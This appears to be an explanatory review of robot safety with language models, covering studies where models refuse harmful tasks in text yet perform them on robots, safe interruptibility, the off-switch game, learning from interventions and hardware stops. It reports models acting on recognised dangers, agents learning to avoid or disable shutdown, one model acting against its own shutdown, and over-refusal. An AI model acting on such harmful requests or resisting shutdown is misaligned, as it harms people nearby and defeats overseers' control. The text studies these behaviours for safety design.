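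Those models are now old, and current ones refuse many more dangerous requests in conversation. But a safe answer in conversation only makes a robot safer if the model also acts on it. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving seven recent models the same five harmful tasks in different ways. One instruction was to stab a doll. The others sounded ordinary but were dangerous because of the objects on the table, such as putting a can on a burner when the can held compressed air. The researchers made little or no attempt to trick the models.

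| What the model had to do | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Give a user written instructions | 73% |
| Describe its plan, having been told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write a program for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Look through the cameras and direct the simulated grippers | 19% |
| Do the same with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Direct the simulated robot's joints | 19% |

The models refused less often on a real two-armed robot too. Six of them directed its grippers in 612 trials and refused in 18%.

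Text answers did not show which model would be safer on the real robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot. With the doll, some models refused more often on the robot than in text. Two Claude models gave instructions every time a user asked for them in text, but on the real robot they and two other models refused 70 of 78 times. Each model's refusals in simulation, however, closely matched its refusals on the real robot.

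The comparison used only five tasks, each with a single wording, so the percentages would probably change with other requests. It is still strong evidence against using a written test to approve a robot, because the models and the harmful tasks stayed the same.

Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, made an even closer comparison using one model, GPT-6 Astra, and a cheap robot arm. Astra was told to put a knife in a toy basket, unlabelled vitamin tablets in a children's snack bowl or chocolate on a cat's platter. It attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and succeeded in four. Grover then showed it the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 and accepted all 15 harmless versions of the tasks.

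With so few trials, the true share the model would decline could be as low as 80%. Grover also tested the question on recorded images rather than in a working robot. But the result shows that the model acted even though it could recognise these dangers from the information it had.

### Why the judgement gets lost

Grover attributes this to the control software, which prompts the model only for the next movement towards the user's goal. The software lets the model give up if a goal is impossible, but has no step for deciding whether the goal is acceptable. Across 464 requests for a movement, the model's notes and summaries mentioned grasping in 95% of cases and the possible harm in three cases. Each time, the model mentioned the harm once, at the start, and continued the task.

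This explanation fits the evidence, but the cause is unproven because Grover did not test other versions of the control software. A safety reminder in the instructions might narrow the gap.

Sun and colleagues found other problems in their records of the real robot. Most often, the model misidentified an object and so never recognised the danger. Sometimes it identified the object but failed to foresee the consequence. In 22 trials of pouring two cleaning products together, Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels correctly 21 times and still attempted the task in 18 of those. In a few trials, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the object was a doll and still stabbed it.

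Better object recognition would therefore solve only part of the problem, which also explains why a list of objects made no difference in simulation. The models also rarely reconsidered after the robot had started a task. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals came at that stage, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already visible in the first image.

Eleven of Grover's 15 trials ended harmlessly because the arm was clumsy. People will lose this accidental protection as robots become more skilful. *HazardArena* (2026) trained a real arm only on safe tasks, then gave it dangerous ones that needed similar movements. The arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones.

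After the researchers added examples of refusal to the training, the arm completed 0.4% of the dangerous tasks and 47.4% of the safe ones. Training a robot to refuse as it acts can therefore work without making it less useful. However, the test covered five groups of tasks, and a robot may not generalise to dangers missing from its training.

### Where a model's judgement belongs

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes using semantic, physical and operational safeguards together rather than relying on the model alone. It compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. The company's models are designed to stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but the company says this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A designer therefore cannot count on that stop when calculating a separation distance.

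Jindal and colleagues hope that better models will eventually help robots meet standards such as ISO 13849-1. Current accuracy falls far short. If a household made one dangerous request a week and the model caught 99% of them, it would miss one about every two years. That is a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which meets only performance level (PL) a, the lowest in the standard.

A fixed limit cannot recognise a dangerous chore, and a language model is too slow and unreliable to limit the force of a collision. A robot needs both, in an order that prevents the model from overriding the limits:

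1. Before the robot moves, a separate check uses the instruction and the camera images to judge whether the task could hurt someone.
2. If the task passes, the main model plans it and proposes movements.
3. The check runs again when someone enters the room, and before any step that is hard to undo, such as pouring a liquid or letting go of a hot pan.
4. A simple safety controller applies fixed limits on force, speed and distance to every movement, and can stop the motors whatever the model proposes.

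Researchers have proposed similar arrangements. Sermanet and colleagues sketched a physically separate "safety brain" that would check instructions before they reach the robot's body, but they did not build the full system. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends safeguards at several points, including an independent monitor that can restrict or stop commands as they reach the robot.

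Grover's check uses the same model that moves the arm, so it doesn't need a second one. But if the model mistakes a can of compressed air for a can of beans when moving the arm, it will probably make the same mistake when checking. A different model would help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, as with two sensors that watch for the same person.

The language model, like a learned detector of people, should only be able to make the robot more cautious, for example by slowing its arm near a child.

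Designers can guard against some common dangers with fixed limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. A temperature sensor in the gripper could prevent the robot from releasing anything hot except on the stove or a marked part of the counter. A locked cupboard keeps cleaning products away from the robot as well as from children.

Refusing too often is also a problem. *LEASH* (2026), which presents a safety layer for different models, reports that some models become overly cautious when people are present. A family whose robot will not carry a cup of water past a child may try to switch off the safety check. Tests should therefore include harmless requests, as Grover's did, and count how many the robot refuses.

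A robot can also do something between obeying and refusing. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), models can ask a clarifying question, carry out the task under added restrictions, recover from a failure or call for human help. The best option depends on when the doubt arises. If the robot notices a toddler only when it is already holding a hot pan, it should put the pan back on the stove before it asks anything.

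## A warehouse robot that learns from being interrupted

Unlike a machine with a fixed program, a robot that learns from experience may behave differently the day after someone presses stop, because the stop becomes part of that experience. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this problem with an imaginary warehouse robot.

The robot uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that bring the most reward. It gets 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it inside. It gets nothing for those trips, so the average reward for outdoor work is 0.5. That is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

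Nobody intended this result. The rewards were set correctly, but the interruptions changed how much reward the robot got from each job. If the robot could do anything to make a shutdown less likely, that would also increase its reward, and Orseau and Armstrong worry mainly that a robot could learn to disable its stop button. A robot could also learn to seek interruptions if they tended to lead to reward.

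Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's memory is not a reliable fix. If people sometimes stop the robot because it is about to drop a box, the remaining trips are mostly successful ones, and the robot overestimates how well it carries boxes.

### Overriding the action

Orseau and Armstrong define an interruption scheme with three parts:

- **When to interrupt.** A function I gives the probability of starting an interruption after the history h so far. An operator's signal can trigger it, or a sensor that detects a cliff edge.
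- **What to do instead.** An interruption policy, π_INT, takes over from the robot's own policy π. It might simply stop all movement.
- **How often to obey.** A number θ between 0 and 1 limits the probability that the interruption takes effect once someone has pressed the button.

The probability that the robot takes action a is then:

θ × I(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ × I(h)) × π(a | h)

The scheme changes the robot's action but nothing else in the task. After a rainy trip, the robot's record correctly shows that it shut down and earned no reward, not that it tried to carry a box and failed.

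A learning method is safely interruptible if the interruptions have no lasting effect on what the robot learns to do. Formally, the following gap has to shrink to zero over time:

V*(h) − V_π(h) → 0

The history h includes all past interruptions. V_π is the robot's expected reward if it continues with what it has learned, and V* is the expected reward from the best possible behaviour. Both assume no further interruptions. A safely interruptible warehouse robot therefore continues to go outside, however often people have carried it back in.

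### Two updates after a rainy trip

Whether a robot has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, keep a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. After every step, they move one estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best available next action, while Sarsa uses the one the robot actually takes.

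Suppose that each job ends with its reward or a shutdown, that future rewards count for 90% of their value, and that each update moves the estimate 20% of the way to the target. Sorting is worth 0.6. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Going outside earns nothing in itself but leads to the box, so its value starts at 0.9. The robot goes out, it rains, and someone shuts it down:

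- Q-learning: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.90
- Sarsa: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.72

A second rainy trip lowers Sarsa's estimate to 0.576, and sorting now looks better. With Q-learning the estimate stays at 0.9, because the best action outside is still to carry a box.

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. Their version, Safe-Sarsa, updates its estimate using an action drawn from the robot's own policy, even if the interruption forced the robot to do something else. In the example, that action would normally be to carry the box, so the estimate again stays at 0.9.

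Q-learning gives no protection if the software records trips incorrectly. If it logged each rainy trip as a failed attempt to carry a box, the value of carrying would fall towards 0.5 and the value of going outside towards 0.45. The robot would then stay indoors under any of the three rules.

### What the theorem requires and leaves out

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible under these conditions:

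- There are finitely many situations and actions, and the robot can get from any situation to any other.
- Rewards are bounded, and the size of the updates shrinks at a suitable rate.
- The robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often, while its random exploration fades away.
- Interruptions depend only on the current situation.
- θ rises towards 1 as learning goes on.

Real robots do not meet all of these conditions. A robot that has smashed a glass bowl cannot return to the situation in which the bowl was whole, and its cameras can produce far more images than any table could hold. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns in a much wider range of environments, but no computer could run that agent. They leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without a table of values, can easily get the same property.

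If interruptions always took effect, the robot might never learn what happens in some situations, so under the condition on θ it can ignore a few. In one permitted schedule, θ is 1 − 1/log t after t steps, which means the robot would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. It would ignore fewer under other schedules, but an emergency stop has to work every time, so the theorem does not cover it.

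The result also holds only as learning time goes to infinity, so it doesn't tell us when the robot will behave well. Nor does it make the interruption itself safe. A robot that expects no interruption would not put its box down before a nightly 2 a.m. shutdown, and Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

Most importantly, they assume that the reward is correct. Suppose people keep stopping the robot because it drives too close to them, and the reward doesn't account for distance. A safely interruptible robot would keep driving too close because it doesn't learn from the stops. Stops for rain shouldn't change how the robot drives, but these stops were meant as corrections and should.

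### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person's decision to stop a robot as information about what the person wants. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

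Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person always judges correctly, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by waiting and leaving the switch alone.

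People make mistakes, however. If the person gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This exceeds 2 only if e is below 0.4. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the limit on e is always the robot's probability of being wrong, so the robot's confidence matters a great deal.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Waiting pays if the person's error rate is below |
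|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would turn out well or badly. They model people who err as more likely to make mistakes when less is at stake. With such people, the robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the person becomes less reliable.

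Their example of an unreliable person is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have a stop button. A child in a kitchen is different because an unnecessary stop there usually does little harm.

### Objections to the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot very uncertain reduces its usefulness, and more so when it has many actions to choose from. The robot does best when its uncertainty matches how much it knows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between a robot too sure of itself to accept an unreliable person's decision and one that asks too often to be useful.

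The game also has no penalty for asking. If each question deducted 1 point, the 90% confident robot would gain nothing by consulting even a perfect judge. With that penalty, a robot that clears forty plates a night would have good reason to stop asking about plates.

Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide. The game also has only one round, whereas a household robot would deal with the same people for years.

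*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes a robot that uses a machine-learning model to estimate a person's preferences. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences, and even then it may not. A model that gives a single confident estimate with no measure of uncertainty is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to defer to the person.

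In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) reviews other theoretical work. Benavoli and colleagues prove that no finite penalty can express the rule that a robot must never disobey a shutdown command. If the penalty is 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 justifies disobeying. The command has to rank above every task, however valuable. Thornley shows that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions of rational choice will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even if they lose something by doing so.

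### How current robots learn from being stopped

Many robots, unlike the warehouse robot, do not learn on the job. Developers train a policy, install it and leave it unchanged until they retrain it on data that can include recorded attempts and human corrections. Stopping the robot might therefore not change its policy until a software update months later.

The distinction between using a robot and training it is becoming less clear, though. *VLRLA* (2026) describes a robot that improves during use from a record of its past actions, rewards and endings, without changing its model's parameters. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained a shared policy while 16 two-armed robots were using it, and sent out a new version every 50 training steps. Stopping one robot could therefore change the others' behavior within hours.

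What the robots learn depends on how the software records the stop. In that fleet, the software recorded an operator's corrections as ordinary actions. This fits Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, which requires recording the action the robot carried out. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise. But if an operator ended an attempt because of rain and the software counted it as a failure, the robots would learn the same false lesson as the warehouse robot.

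The robotics company Physical Intelligence treats a takeover as a demonstration. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes, and on some of the hardest tasks their method roughly halved the failure rate:

1. The robot attempts the task, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. Someone labels the attempt a success or a failure. Each step costs one point, and a failure costs a large number of points.
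3. A second network learns to predict the remaining cost from any moment.
4. The software marks each action as positive or negative, depending on whether it led to a better result than predicted. It always marks the expert's actions as positive.
5. The policy learns from all the actions with their marks. In use, the software asks it for positive ones.

The predictions in the third step reflect what actually happened, including what the expert did, so in this respect the method resembles Sarsa. If a stop turns an attempt into a failure, the method rates everything leading up to it lower. A skilful rescue raises the rating of the moments before it, which could teach the robot to be careless where help usually arrives. Both effects follow from how the predictions are calculated, but they may be small for an arm folding shirts, which has little influence over when people step in.

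Other methods penalise the robot when a person steps in. *Res-HIL* (2026) applies the penalty to the robot's last few steps before the intervention, with the largest penalty on the final step. *UniIntervene* (2026) includes a penalty for human interventions in the robot's training objective. These penalties make sense if people step in only when the robot has done something wrong. They would make the problem worse in the warehouse, where a penalty of 0.2 per stop would lower the average value of an outdoor trip from 0.5 to 0.4.

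*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses corrections to limit what the robot may learn. If people always lower a charging plug to the same height but vary its sideways position, the robot has to stay close to that height but may find its own sideways position. The update uses the next action that the current policy would choose, much as Safe-Sarsa does. On three real tasks and one simulated task, robots trained this way averaged a 91.2% success rate, compared with 57.5% for a method that stored the corrections in place of the robot's own proposals.

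A stop could also be a clue to a rule that nobody has stated. *OopsieRecover* (2026) combines a person's correction with a few words of explanation, then uses a model that processes images and language to suggest possible reasons for the correction, such as that the robot should not tilt a mug while putting it down. The robot then applies the rule only where it is relevant, without retraining. Of these methods, this one comes closest to identifying why the person stepped in, and that reason distinguishes a stop for rain from a stop for dangerous driving.

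### How good the corrections are

Amin and colleagues always mark an expert's actions as positive, which assumes that experts are always right. The company is more cautious in its announcement of *π∗0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025), where it says that corrections are limited by a person's ability to choose the right moment to intervene and then do better than the robot.

*Q-OIL* (2026) measured this with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. It was no better in the other 30% to 48%, a range that would fall on both sides of the 40% limit in the off-switch example. The comparison is loose, because someone can be right to stop a robot and then steer it badly. It still suggests that software should give more weight to a person stepping in than to the exact movement that followed.

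The participants also tended to step in when the robot had stalled. A robot trained on such interventions mostly learns to keep making progress and learns little about danger. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a similar limitation in ThriftyDAgger, a method in which the robot itself asks for help. ThriftyDAgger estimates risk as the chance of failing the task rather than the chance of hurting someone, so the survey treats human takeover as an addition to physical safety mechanisms and not a replacement.

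Researchers often report how rarely people had to intervene as a sign of progress. A falling intervention rate can mean that the robot has improved, or that it has learned to avoid places or tasks where people tend to stop it. Engineers could check by stopping a robot at random on half of its outdoor trips, retraining it on the logs and comparing it with a copy retrained without those stops. If the first robot chooses outdoor work less often, the stops have changed its behaviour even though they were unrelated to its performance.

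It would also help to record why each stop happened. Software can then use corrections to train the robot without penalising it for stops caused by rain. If a stop prevented an injury, a person needs to investigate it before anyone retrains the robot.

### Keeping the stop separate from the policy

Both theories concern whether a robot that could interfere with its stop button would have a reason to. Designers can avoid much of the problem by making sure the robot cannot interfere. In at least one demonstration, a language model controlling a robot acted against its own shutdown. Perez concludes from software experiments that instructions and training cannot reliably enforce a stop, and that it must depend on controls the system cannot alter, disable or get around.

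A factory arm whose emergency stop cuts power to the motors already works this way, because the policy cannot switch the power back on, whatever it has learned. To keep it that way, the policy should have no access to the safety controller's software and no way to reset a stop, and the button should be where the robot cannot reach or block it.

Many AI systems lack such a control. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm involving AI, and found that nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 suitable for analysis. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly the technical means to stop the machine when the harm was physical, and mostly the legal authority to do so for harms such as fraud.

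The emergency button should also be separate from the one for teaching, because someone in danger needs a circuit with a known failure rate. In *PAKT* (2026), a person holds down a button to pause the policy and guide the arm by hand, and the software adds the movements to the training data. This is a convenient way to correct a robot, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the force the arm might exert.

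An independent circuit ensures that the warehouse robot stops when someone presses the button, whatever it has learned. The robot can still learn to stay indoors, because that comes from the training data.

An emergency stop is difficult for a humanoid because it needs its balance policy to stay upright. According to *Physical AI*, the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 lets an emergency stop leave the power on if this prevents further hazards and the system monitors the standstill. An independent circuit can then trigger the stop and check that the robot has stopped, but software still has to carry it out.

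Developers can have a separate controller stop the robot, and leave that controller unchanged when they retrain the policy that does the work. If one policy did both, training it on a log full of stops could change how the robot stops. Developers also have to repeat the stopping tests after each update, because the new working policy may put the robot into postures from which the old controller cannot stop it safely.
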